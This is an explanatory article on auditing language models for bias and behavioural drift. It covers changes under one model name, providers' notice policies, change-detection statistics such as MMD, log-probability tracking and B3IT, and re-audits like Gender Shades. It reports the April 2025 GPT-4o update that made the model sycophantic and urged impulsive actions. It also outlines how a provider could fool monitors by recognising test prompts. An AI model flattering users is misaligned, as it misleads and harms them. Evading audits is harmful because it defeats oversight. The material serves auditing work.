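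Only one of the 2025 models, OpenAI's snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, was still available for a repeat. Facchini ran it on 14 September 2025, on 14 September 2026 and again five weeks later. The prompt files from the two September runs are identical byte for byte, so an accidental edit to the test cannot explain a difference between their results.

The model invested every time, so the results are about how much it invested. Facchini reports differences as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. The first figure in the table, 0.47, means founders from elite universities received about €17,000 more, on an average investment of about €121,000.

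| Effect on the amount invested (*d*) | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name* | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese name* | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish name* | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx name* | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma name* | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| University in China, not the US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
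| University in the UK, not the US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

*Compared with White American names.

A joint test of all nine effects gives *p* = 0.005, so differences this large between the two September runs would be rare if the pattern had stayed the same. The preference for elite universities shrank by about a fifth, and the preference for French names disappeared. In an exploratory breakdown, nearly all of the drop in the elite-university preference came from founders who had studied in the United States. Their premium for attending an elite university fell from about €29,000 to €18,000, while the premium hardly changed for founders who had studied in the other two countries.

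The evidence for any one of these changes is weaker. Facchini's strictest test uses the 36 founder names, not the 5,400 answers, as its units of analysis and corrects for making nine comparisons. None of the nine changes passes, with *p* at 0.131 for French names and 0.585 for elite universities. The test includes only six French names, so the model's reaction to two or three of them could account for the result, and a different six might show no change.

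The strict test is right for a claim about French founders in general. Someone who only wants to know whether the snapshot still treats these 36 names as it did in 2025 can compare the individual answers. In that comparison, after the same correction, *p* is below 0.001 for French names and 0.029 for elite universities. The data also rule out a change of 0.20 or more in the elite effect.

The October run helps separate a lasting change from ordinary variation. In those five weeks the elite effect changed by 0.01, compared with 0.10 over the year. The effects for female founders and for Latinx names changed about as much in five weeks as in twelve months, and the effect for Kurdish names changed more than half as much, so their yearly changes may be noise. However, one repeat is limited evidence, and effects can change more than this in five weeks. Over the same period, the elite effect in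 Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 under an unchanged name.

Facchini cannot tell from the answers alone whether OpenAI altered the snapshot's serving configuration or replaced its weights. The gap in the 2025 records adds to the uncertainty, because the only evidence that gpt-4.1 produced the first set of results is the code that sent the requests.

An investment fund relying on the 2025 audit would still have been right that the model favors founders from elite universities, but it would have overestimated that preference by about a quarter. It would also have guarded against a preference for French names that the model no longer showed.

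### Seven weeks under one name

Large changes can also happen much faster. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested whether models answer moral questions consistently. A model that says yes to "do you approve?" should say no to "do you oppose?", and its answer should not depend on whether "yes" or "no" is listed first.

Huang compared 768 matched trials of the snapshot Claude Sonnet 4.6, run in June and August 2026. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the effect of the options' order fell from 0.176 to 0.091. The effect of swapping "approve" for "oppose" was 0.273 in both months, so an auditor who measured only that effect would have found no change.

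Other behaviour changed more. When Huang requested a low level of reasoning, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of the June trials and none of the August trials, a larger change than the minor differences Anthropic warns of. It also began refusing to answer two dilemmas about veterinary practice that it had previously answered.

The order effect halved in a comparison of only 11 matched groups of questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, although two larger comparisons showed drops of 41% and 48%. Huang sent the questions through a command-line program that adds its own text to each request, and checked that this text had stayed the same apart from dates and version numbers. Huang found no notice of the changes and could not identify their cause.

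### Two incidents that providers explained

Outsiders rarely learn why a model's behaviour changed. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of a change that had gone wrong.

An April 2025 update to GPT‑4o made the model markedly sycophantic, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. GPT‑4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

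OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. Late on Sunday OpenAI rewrote the system prompt, which removed much of the harm within hours. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o referred to the old model, the updated model, the updated model with new instructions, and the old model again. An audit done that Saturday would have accurately described a system that lasted about three days.

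Before release, the update had looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations measured sycophancy. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Reynolds describes this difficulty with combined changes.

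OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected "a fairly subtle update." It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all under the same name, so a finding about "GPT-4o in ChatGPT" is hard to interpret without a date. OpenAI has since promised to announce changes to ChatGPT's models even when it considers them subtle.

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse or inconsistent answers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), this first looked like normal variation, but the company later traced it to three accidental faults in the infrastructure that serves the models, which runs on three kinds of hardware. Some users suspected that Anthropic was lowering quality at busy times to save money. Willison's blog post *Anthropic* quotes the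 company's report as saying that it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, shows how long users waited for an explanation. Anthropic opened the incident in early September, weeks after the faults began. On 12 September it announced that it had found the causes and applied fixes, and that one of the faults had also affected an older model, Claude Opus 3. It published the full report on 17 September.

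The faults were intermittent, so an audit in late August could have mixed normal answers with degraded ones. Its average would then have matched neither the working system nor the faulty one, and nobody could have reproduced the result after the repair. The audit might still have accurately recorded what customers received that month, which is what matters to someone whose application the tool rejected then.

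### What providers promise

Facchini also examined what providers commit to in writing, based on 43 passages from the public documents and contracts of OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Together AI, which hosts other developers' models. The stated notice periods range from none to six months.

| Company | Minimum notice stated for generally available models | Notice given for a model in the study |
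|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months, for the gpt-4.1 snapshot |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months, for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None needed yet |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Only a removal date published, for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None | About 3½ months, for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

Facchini could compare promised and actual notice in two cases, and in both the provider gave half the notice it had promised. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down the gpt-4.1 snapshot on 14 January 2027. Its policy permits shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason.

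These periods appear in documentation, which a provider can edit at any time. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay stable or that the provider will announce changes to it, and all of them let the provider change or discontinue the service. A dissatisfied customer's only option is to leave, since they cannot insist on keeping the audited model. Large customers may negotiate better terms in private contracts, which Facchini did not see. Facchini also coded the passages alone, with a language model's help, so the coding cannot be compared with a second reader's.

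The notice periods in the table mainly concern the end of a model's life, so auditors would still have a problem even if a provider kept every promise there. Providers publish dates for retirements and redirects, but mostly not for changes in how they serve a model. OpenAI says that its infrastructure configuration changes a few times a year and can alter a model's output, but it does not list the dates. Facchini therefore cannot match the shift in the gpt-4.1 results to any event. The only dated change of this kind in the documents was the relaunch of Fable 5 with a new filter.

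### Why providers change models without notice

Safety is the best reason for a provider to change a system before telling customers. If OpenAI had given customers two weeks' warning before editing GPT-4o's system prompt, the model would have kept encouraging impulsive decisions in the meantime. Advance details of a new filter could also help the people it targets evade it.

Providers compete on capability and cost, which, as Facchini argues, constantly gives them reasons to retrain, redirect and retire models. They may also judge a change too small to mention, as OpenAI did in April 2025. That judgement is unreliable when a provider does not know how its customers use the model. A formatting change that improves a chat window can stop another company's software from running, as the 2023 programming results showed.

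None of this is a reason for a provider to leave a change unrecorded after making it. An auditor seldom needs to know about an urgent fix beforehand. A dated entry the next day, listing the affected model names and whether the weights, the filter or the default settings had changed, would be enough to warn readers of an earlier audit that its findings might no longer apply. The entry would not have to reveal how the filter works.

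Such a log can only contain changes the provider knows about. Anthropic's log would have been blank for most of August 2025, even though some of its customers were already getting worse answers.

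## Testing whether the model or the measured bias has changed

The manager with the March report could hire someone to check whether the model behind the CV tool has changed, or whether the 2.0-point gap has changed. These are separate checks and can give different results. If the provider moves the model to new hardware, the probabilities behind its answers shift slightly, and a sensitive test may detect a change even though the gap is still 2.0 points. The gap among real applicants can also widen while the model stays the same, for instance because one group starts using chatbots more.

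Monitoring a model every hour can cost less than a dollar a year, whereas measuring a bias gap takes thousands of applications. An auditor can therefore use monitoring to decide when to measure the gap again, but a check that finds no change in the model does not count as a new bias audit.

### Comparing samples of text

An auditor with black-box access can only compare a model's answers, which vary even when the model stays the same. The auditor therefore collects many answers on two dates and tests whether both samples could have come from the same distribution.

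*Model Equality Testing* (2024) does this with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any two answers, let *k* be the number of positions at which they have the same token. If *x* and *x*′ are March answers and *y* and *y*′ are autumn answers, then

MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)].

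If the model hasn't changed, answers from different dates agree as often as answers from the same date, and the statistic is close to zero. To find out how large the statistic could be by chance, the auditor pools the March and autumn answers, splits them at random into two groups, and calculates the statistic again. After 1,000 random splits, the p-value is the share that gave a statistic at least as large as the real one.

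The method needs only text, so it works with any API. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts it with a rank-based test that compares each answer from the API with about 100 answers from the auditor's own copy of the model. The auditor can run a copy only if the developer has published the weights. *AgentProv* (2026) applies MMD to AI agents by comparing which tools they choose instead of which words they write.

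MMD often misses small changes. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether it could detect that a provider had swapped a model for a lower-precision copy. For the smaller models, it detected the swap in fewer than 20% of trials and usually in about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. They also trained classifiers to recognise which version had written a text. These were right 48% to 52% of the time, about as often as guessing would be, although similar classifiers had told entirely different models apart about 98% of the time.

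Another approach compares features of the text, such as its emotional tone or the variety of its vocabulary. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for each feature. The test compares the share of texts at or below each value of the feature in two samples and takes the largest difference, so it can detect changes in spread or shape as well as in the average. Dima and colleagues had each of five OpenAI models write 2,000 reviews, 1,200 news stories and 1,200 tweets, and the tests could distinguish between models. But these were openly different models, so the result is only weak evidence that the tests would detect subtle updates.

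Testing many features also produces false alarms. With 20 independent features and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The usual remedy, which Dima and colleagues use, is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold for each becomes 0.25%.

### Tracking log probabilities

Some APIs return the log probability of each token and of its most likely alternatives. Suppose an update lowers a model's probability of answering "yes" from 70% to 68%. An auditor who sees only the answers needs thousands of them to detect the change. With log probabilities, the auditor can see it directly, as a drop from about −0.357 to −0.386.

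Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. The log probabilities vary a little between identical requests, partly because servers process each request in a batch with other people's. The researchers therefore repeat the request and average the log probability of each token *i*. They then compare the averages from the two dates with

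*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*ā*ᵢ⁽¹⁾ − *ā*ᵢ⁽²⁾|,

where *n* is the number of different tokens, and get a p-value by shuffling, as with MMD.

The TinyChange benchmark measures how sensitive a method is to small changes in a model. It contains 290 slightly altered variants, 58 for each of five openly available models, made by fine-tuning the model on 1 to 512 examples, adding random noise to its weights or deleting some of them. A method's score, the AUC, is the chance that it gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Log probability tracking scored 0.915 and could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

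The main obstacle is access to log probabilities. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many providers, and it lists each provider's version of a model as a separate endpoint. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned log probabilities. Cai and colleagues found in March 2025 that OpenAI returned them but Anthropic did not.

Frequent checks also need a strict threshold. An hourly test at the 5% level would produce about 438 false alarms a year. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months, they reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, but no provider gave them details, so nobody outside the providers knows how many were false alarms. A threshold this strict will miss some of the tiny changes the method can detect on the benchmark.

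### Prompts on which the model is undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that gets similar sensitivity without log probabilities by using prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied.

A language model gives each possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ and converts the scores to probabilities with

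*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where *T* is the temperature. If two tokens tie for the highest score and no other comes close, each appears about half the time. Now suppose an update raises one of the two scores by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the split becomes 50.25% to 49.75%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the odds become e¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1, and the model gives practically the same answer every time.

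The paper's main theorem generalises this example. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for detecting a small change falls to zero if one token has the highest score, but grows without limit for almost every possible change to the weights if two or more tokens tie for the highest score. Rounding and small server fluctuations make ties common enough to use, though exact ties should otherwise be extremely rare.

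The procedure has three steps:

1. Send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep five that produce more than one answer.
2. Send each of the five 50 times to record its usual mix of answers.
3. At each later check, send each of them three times and compare the answers with the recorded mix.

Three answers to one prompt are not enough to tell whether the model has changed. If two tokens are tied and the model has not changed, all three answers will be the same with probability 2 × (½)³, or 25%. An auditor who treated the absence of one token as proof of change would therefore raise a false alarm in one check out of four, on average. B3IT therefore averages the differences over the five prompts. Collecting ten answers to a single prompt would also reduce the false-alarm rate, to 0.2%.

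Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, so B3IT's scores are only roughly comparable with those from 2025. The costs are for hourly checks at OpenAI's price for GPT-4.1.

| Method | What the auditor needs | TinyChange AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2025 test, five models* | | | |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
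| 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text | 0.670 | $146 |
| *2026 test, nine models* | | | |
| B3IT | First token | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Model equality testing, temperature zero | Text | 0.88 | $67 |

B3IT scored 0.87 at detecting a single step of fine-tuning. It found usable prompts for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. Over 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, it detected eight lasting changes, one of which matched an entry in the provider's changelog. The prompts are specific to each model, so the auditor has to search again when the model is replaced. The method also needs a temperature near zero and access to the first token the model generates, so it would probably not work on GPT-6 Astra.

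None of these methods shows what caused a change. Monitoring the provider's API also wouldn't detect an edit the software company made to its own system prompt, so the manager would need someone to test the CV tool itself.

### What a dishonest provider could hide

These methods work best on providers that are not trying to defeat them. Cai and colleagues describe several ways to hide a substitution. A provider could recognise test prompts and answer only those with the advertised model. It could send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, which makes the substitution harder to detect statistically. Or it could stop returning information such as log probabilities. Asking a model for its name is even less reliable than these methods, because a line in the system prompt can change the answer.

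A provider can easily recognise a one-letter prompt that arrives every hour. Auditors can make it harder for providers to evade the test by keeping their prompts secret, changing them and making them look like ordinary requests, but this raises the cost. Chauvin and colleagues argue that a provider that treats test prompts differently risks inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would hurt it more than an undisclosed update would. Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware that can certify which model is running, but that requires the provider's cooperation.

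Ordinary commercial decisions can also interfere with testing. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which makes one-token tests impossible there.

### How large a change a test can miss

A safety auditor usually wants to know whether a model has become more willing to do something harmful. An alarm from B3IT does not show this, so the auditor has to ask the safety questions again and compare the rates. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, objects that such comparisons are rarely reported with the smallest change they could have detected.

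Kaplan's method checks whether a set of test questions can reliably detect a change in a model. It starts with a null test, in which the same model answers every question twice, so the two sets of answers should differ only by chance. On questions about whether a model seeks more resources or access than its task needs, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 null tests, which is the 5% expected by chance. Kaplan then fine-tuned two small open models on known proportions of harmful medical advice to confirm that the questions detect a real change.

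The test's minimum detectable drift is the smallest change it would detect 80% of the time at the 5% level, which equals 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the smallest change Kaplan could detect in self-interested answers was about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and settings. With 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. If a model went from refusing 87% of those requests to refusing 77%, an auditor would more often than not report no significant change.

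Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions. Using a better AI model to grade the answers would help much less, since the grader accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability. When a test detects no change, Kaplan also reports how large a change would still be consistent with the data. If the 90% interval runs from −3 to +2 points, for example, the auditor can rule out a drift of more than 3 points in either direction, but cannot say that there was none.

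A repeat audit also has to use the same settings. One model that Kaplan had fine-tuned on 75% harmful advice gave self-interested answers about as often as its control when it reasoned before answering, but with reasoning switched off, its rate of acceptable answers was 30 points lower. The unmodified model's results varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so a difference of that size between two audits may come from the servers.

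### Audits designed to cover later models

An auditor could instead try to choose questions whose answers say something about future models as well. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, worked out what this would take. They consider a model *h*\* that accepts or rejects each person *x*, and a set *H* of models that the company might use, which they assume the auditor knows. The disparity is

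μ(*h*) = Pr(*h* accepts *x* | group 1) − Pr(*h* accepts *x* | group 0).

The auditor asks the model about a set of cases *S* and produces an estimate μ̂ of its disparity. The audit is ε-manipulation-proof if |μ(*h*) − μ̂| ≤ ε for every model *h* in *H* that gives the same answers on *S* as the audited model *h*\*. If the company later switches to another model in *H* that gives those same answers, the published disparity is still correct to within ε.

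To count the questions needed, let *V* be the set of models consistent with the answers so far. If the disparities in *V* span no more than 2ε, the auditor can stop, so Cost(*V*) = 0. Otherwise

Cost(*V*) = 1 + min over *x* of max over *y* of Cost(*V* after learning that the answer to *x* is *y*).

The formula assumes that the auditor picks the most useful question and gets the least helpful answer. Yan and Zhang prove that Cost(*H*) questions are always enough for an accurate estimate, and that no deterministic method can guarantee one with fewer.

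Cost(*H*) can be very large. Suppose group 1 has 10,000 members, the company rejects everyone in group 0, and *H* includes every possible pattern of decisions about group 1. A random sample of about 24 members of group 1 is enough to estimate the current disparity to within 25 points, with 90% confidence. But if the auditor asks about 5,000 members and the company rejects them all, it can later accept the other 5,000 without contradicting any of its answers, which would raise the disparity from 0 to 50 points. A language model can produce so many patterns of decisions that it is closer to this example than to a simple scoring formula.

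Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that a company cannot make useful updates if it must keep its answers to all the audit questions the same and those questions nearly determine the model. For example, a lender could not replace a formula that had stopped working when the market changed, even if the replacement treated both groups exactly as before.

They suggest fixing the disparity instead of the answers. The company tells the auditor which class of models *F* it may switch to, and the auditor no longer needs to know what class the current model came from. The permitted updates, which Ajarra and Basu call the prospect class, are

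{*f* in *F* : |μ(*f*) − μ(*f*\*)| ≤ ε},

where *f*\* is the model in *F* whose disparity is closest to that of the audited model. A weak audit finds one such model, and a strong audit finds them all.

Their main theorem concerns how many labelled cases a weak audit needs. It depends on the SP dimension of *F*, short for statistical parity, which measures how many different patterns of treatment across the two groups the models in *F* can produce. The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, the standard measure of how hard a class of models is to learn, because it merges patterns that discriminate in the same way. In their example, straight-line classifiers with two input features can label three people in eight ways, which reduce to five distinct patterns of treatment. For an error of ε and a failure probability of δ, any weak audit needs at least on the order of SP(*F*)/ε² cases.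 If neither group is a tiny part of the sample, their method needs at most on the order of

(1/ε²) · max{log(1/δ), SP(*F*) · log(1/ε)}.

A weak audit is therefore possible exactly when SP(*F*) is finite.

Ajarra and Basu also tried the method on two small datasets, replacing a logistic regression model with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 cases, the estimated disparity was off by 2.3 points on criminal-justice records and 0.8 points on student records. An error of 2.3 points would be much larger than the gap in the CV tool.

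Taken literally, the definition would exclude an update that removed a 10-point disparity from the prospect class, because the update would not preserve the disparity. It would also admit an update that kept the average the same but rejected a different set of people. A regulator would probably do better to set an upper limit on the disparity and let companies reduce it. Ajarra and Basu leave language models to future work, so for now auditors of tools like the supermarket's have to keep measuring the disparity.

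### Monitoring a gap continuously

Repeating an ordinary significance test raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many features does. Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the tool is fair throughout. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that avoids this problem, so an auditor can check the result after every new case and stop at any time.

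Imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets that the tool is unfair. Before each pair of decisions, one from each group, the sceptic chooses a stake λ between −½ and ½. If *Y*₀ and *Y*₁ are the two decisions (1 for yes and 0 for no), the sceptic's wealth changes from *K*ₜ₋₁ to

*K*ₜ = *K*ₜ₋₁ · (1 + λₜ(*Y*₀ − *Y*₁)).

If the tool treats the groups equally, no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a sceptic who starts with $1 ever reaches $1/α is then at most α. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, the auditor raises the alarm only when the sceptic's wealth reaches $20. This guarantee holds however often anyone checks the wealth.

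In the March data, the White-named applicant alone got a yes in 4.2% of pairs, and the Black-named applicant alone in 2.2%. The best constant stake for those rates is 0.31, so the wealth grows by 31% after each pair of the first kind and shrinks by 31% after each pair of the second. On average, it would reach $20 after about 940 pairs. Auditors would need more pairs in practice, because they have to learn the best stake from earlier ones.

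If a gap of size Δ opens after *n* cases, Chugg and colleagues prove that the expected time to an alarm is at most on the order of *n* + (1/Δ²) · log(1/(Δ²α)). Halving the gap makes the second term a little more than four times as large. They also switched from a fair model to an unfair one partway through a test on US census data. The betting method's false-alarm rate stayed within its guaranteed limit, while repeating ordinary tests without a correction produced a much higher rate.

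The basic version would eventually raise an alarm about the CV tool even if nothing had changed since March, because it tests for any gap at all. The manager would need the version with a tolerance, which subtracts an allowed gap ε from the difference before each bet. With ε at 3 points, an alarm would mean the gap had grown beyond 3 points. The guarantee of an eventual alarm also assumes that the gap persists. A fault that lasts a week may end before the wealth reaches the threshold.

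### How many cases a re-audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the gap between men's and women's selection rates has changed by 3 percentage points since the last audit. Both rates are near 50%. The auditor uses a two-sided test at the 5% level and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size if it has occurred.

In this test, an estimate more than 1.96 standard errors from zero counts as a change. To be detected 80% of the time, the true change must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.80 in total, which is where Kaplan's figure comes from.

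With fresh samples, the auditor estimates four separate rates, one for each group in each wave. Each has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / *n* = 0.25/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases per group per wave. The variance of the change in the gap is the sum of all four, or 1/*n*, so the standard error is 1/√*n*. Setting 0.03 = 2.80/√*n* gives

*n* = (2.80 / 0.03)² ≈ 8,700.

The auditor can instead send the old cases through the new version. Each case then scores +1 if its outcome changes from no to yes, −1 if it changes from yes to no, and 0 if it stays the same. If a share *f* of the outcomes flip, the variance of these scores is very close to *f*, because the average change is small. With two groups, the variance of the change in the gap is 2*f*/*n*. If 10% of outcomes flip, this is 0.2/*n*, and

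*n* = 0.2 × (2.80 / 0.03)² ≈ 1,700.

| Change in the gap | Fresh cases, per group per wave | Same cases rerun, 10% flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 78,400 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 19,600 | 3,900 |
| 3 points | 8,700 | 1,700 |
| 5 points | 3,100 | 630 |

Rerunning the same cases saves effort because most of them come out the same way both times and add no noise. The saving disappears if half of the outcomes flip, as would happen if the two versions' outcomes were independent. Some outcomes flip even when nothing has changed, so the auditor should run the cases twice on the same day to count these flips.

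The March test instead gains precision by matching applications across names. With 10,000 fresh pairs in each wave, the standard error of the change in the gap is √2 × 0.25, or about 0.36 points, and the test can detect a change of 1.0 point. Rerunning the March pairs might detect an even smaller change, but an auditor concerned about this year's applicants needs fresh cases.

### Comparing an updated model with the old one

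A company that has kept its old model can run both versions on the same new cases. The old model then shows what would have happened without the updates. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, studied how often this design leads to the right conclusion. For each reporting period *t*, they take the gap between two groups in the updated model, *g*ᵤ, and in the frozen original, *g*𝒻. Over *T* periods, the effect of updating, in percentage points, is

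*D* = (100/*T*) Σ (|*g*ᵤ,ₜ| − |*g*𝒻,ₜ|).

A negative *D* means updating reduced the disparity on average. The gaps are in error rates, such as how often the tool rejects suitable applicants, so the auditor also has to know which applicants were suitable.

The absolute values distort the estimated change in the gap. Even if the true gap is zero, a sample will show a small gap in one direction or the other, and the absolute value makes it positive either way. In one of Ceross and Zhu's examples, the old model has no gap and the updated model has a gap of 5 points. With 500 cases from one group and 2,000 from the other in each period, the old model appears to have a gap of about 2 points, so the estimated increase is about 3 points on average instead of 5. Averaging over ten periods makes the estimate more stable, but it is still about 2 points too low on average.

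Ceross and Zhu then simulated 2,000 audits of models with known histories, using 1,250 cases in each of ten periods. An audit counted as conclusive if its 95% interval lay entirely below −0.5 points, entirely above +0.5 points or entirely between the two. They calculated the interval in two standard ways. The percentile method resamples the data 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results. The basic method reflects that interval around the original estimate, which keeps its width but can change its position.

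| Interval | Contains the true value | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92.20% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 84.55% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |

Neither method's interval contained the true value 95% of the time. The basic method gave almost five times as many correct conclusions, but 10.3% of its conclusive results were wrong, against 3.7% for the percentile method. In 13 of its 43 errors, the basic method showed a reduction in disparity that had not happened. These figures come from one selected simulation setting, and in some others the basic interval was more accurate. A company that tried both methods and published the more favourable result could easily mislead its regulator.

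Ceross and Zhu recommend choosing the margin before looking at the results. They also recommend reporting each group's rates beside the gap, because the gap can shrink when the tool gets worse for the group it used to favour. Their design requires access to the old model. Once the provider has retired it, an outside auditor can only compare the new model's answers with saved answers to the old cases.

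## What carries over to successor models

Researchers can check whether a finding carries over to a successor by repeating the audit on the new model. A well-known early case involved face-analysis software.

### The Gender Shades re-audit

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial services from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that classify the person in a photograph as male or female. Their study, *Gender Shades*, used portraits of members of parliament, nearly half of them women and nearly half darker-skinned. All three services did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates that Şimşek (2019) gives as 20.8% to 34.7%.

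The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017, and all three released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added services from Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

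| Service | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4 points |

Microsoft's 2017 gap was almost fourteen times as large as the gap in its 2018 service, and IBM's old gap was about twice its new one, so the earlier figures would have overstated both. But darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate in all three updated services, so the earlier finding about which group the software served worst remained correct.

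Publicity may have pushed the named companies to act. VentureBeat reported that Amazon's Rekognition misclassified darker-skinned women as men 31% of the time, compared with 1.5% for Microsoft's service. But nobody had run the test on Amazon's or Kairos's software in 2017, so the comparison cannot show that the unnamed companies had improved less. The new versions may also do better on these portraits than on other faces. The researchers gave no company the photographs, but their paper contained enough information to rebuild the set.

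Raji and Buolamwini measured an error rate of 16.97% for darker-skinned women in the new version of IBM's software, down from 34.7% in the earlier version. IBM's own repeat of the test put the rate at 3.46%, but it counted only answers in which the software was at least 99% confident. This scoring rule made nearly as much difference to the rate as the new version did.

In January 2019, AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* objected that the re-audit had used "an outdated version" of the software and said Amazon had significantly improved it in November, three months after the test. The objection was fair with respect to Amazon's current customers, but the August result was still valid for the version tested. To show that the new version was better, Amazon cited a different test, on photographs of 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic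 groups, in which it found no significant difference in accuracy.

A test with 1,000 women in a group would have clearly shown an error rate of 31%. The contrast could be due to better software, easier photographs, or a confidence threshold like IBM's. Amazon could have distinguished between these explanations by running the November version on the original photographs with the original scoring, but the researchers had not shared the photographs.

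Amazon also pointed out that the audit tested facial analysis, which estimates attributes such as gender, not facial recognition, which police forces use to match faces. A group of AI researchers replied that "bias found in one system is cause for concern in the other," according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later found evidence for this concern when it tested 189 face-matching algorithms. False-match rates were 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. But the differences varied so much from one algorithm to another that nobody could have worked out Rekognition's matching errors from its gender-classification errors.

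### Four replacements in one investment test

Facchini repeated the venture-capital audit on successors to the four language models tested in September 2025. The table shows how much more each model invested in founders from elite universities, counting refusals as zero, and also gives this difference as Cohen's *d*.

| Provider | Original | Successor | *d*, original | *d*, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
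| OpenAI | €13,000 | €25,000 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Google | €32,100 | €21,100 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | €31,400 | €75,100 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | €24,100 | €19,700 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

All of these models favoured elite founders. So did Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1, which had no predecessor in the study. The preference appeared again when Facchini repeated the 2026 tests five weeks later, and it was positive in all 16 runs. But in every pair, the successor's overall pattern of preferences, including those for gender, origin and country of study, differed significantly from the original's.

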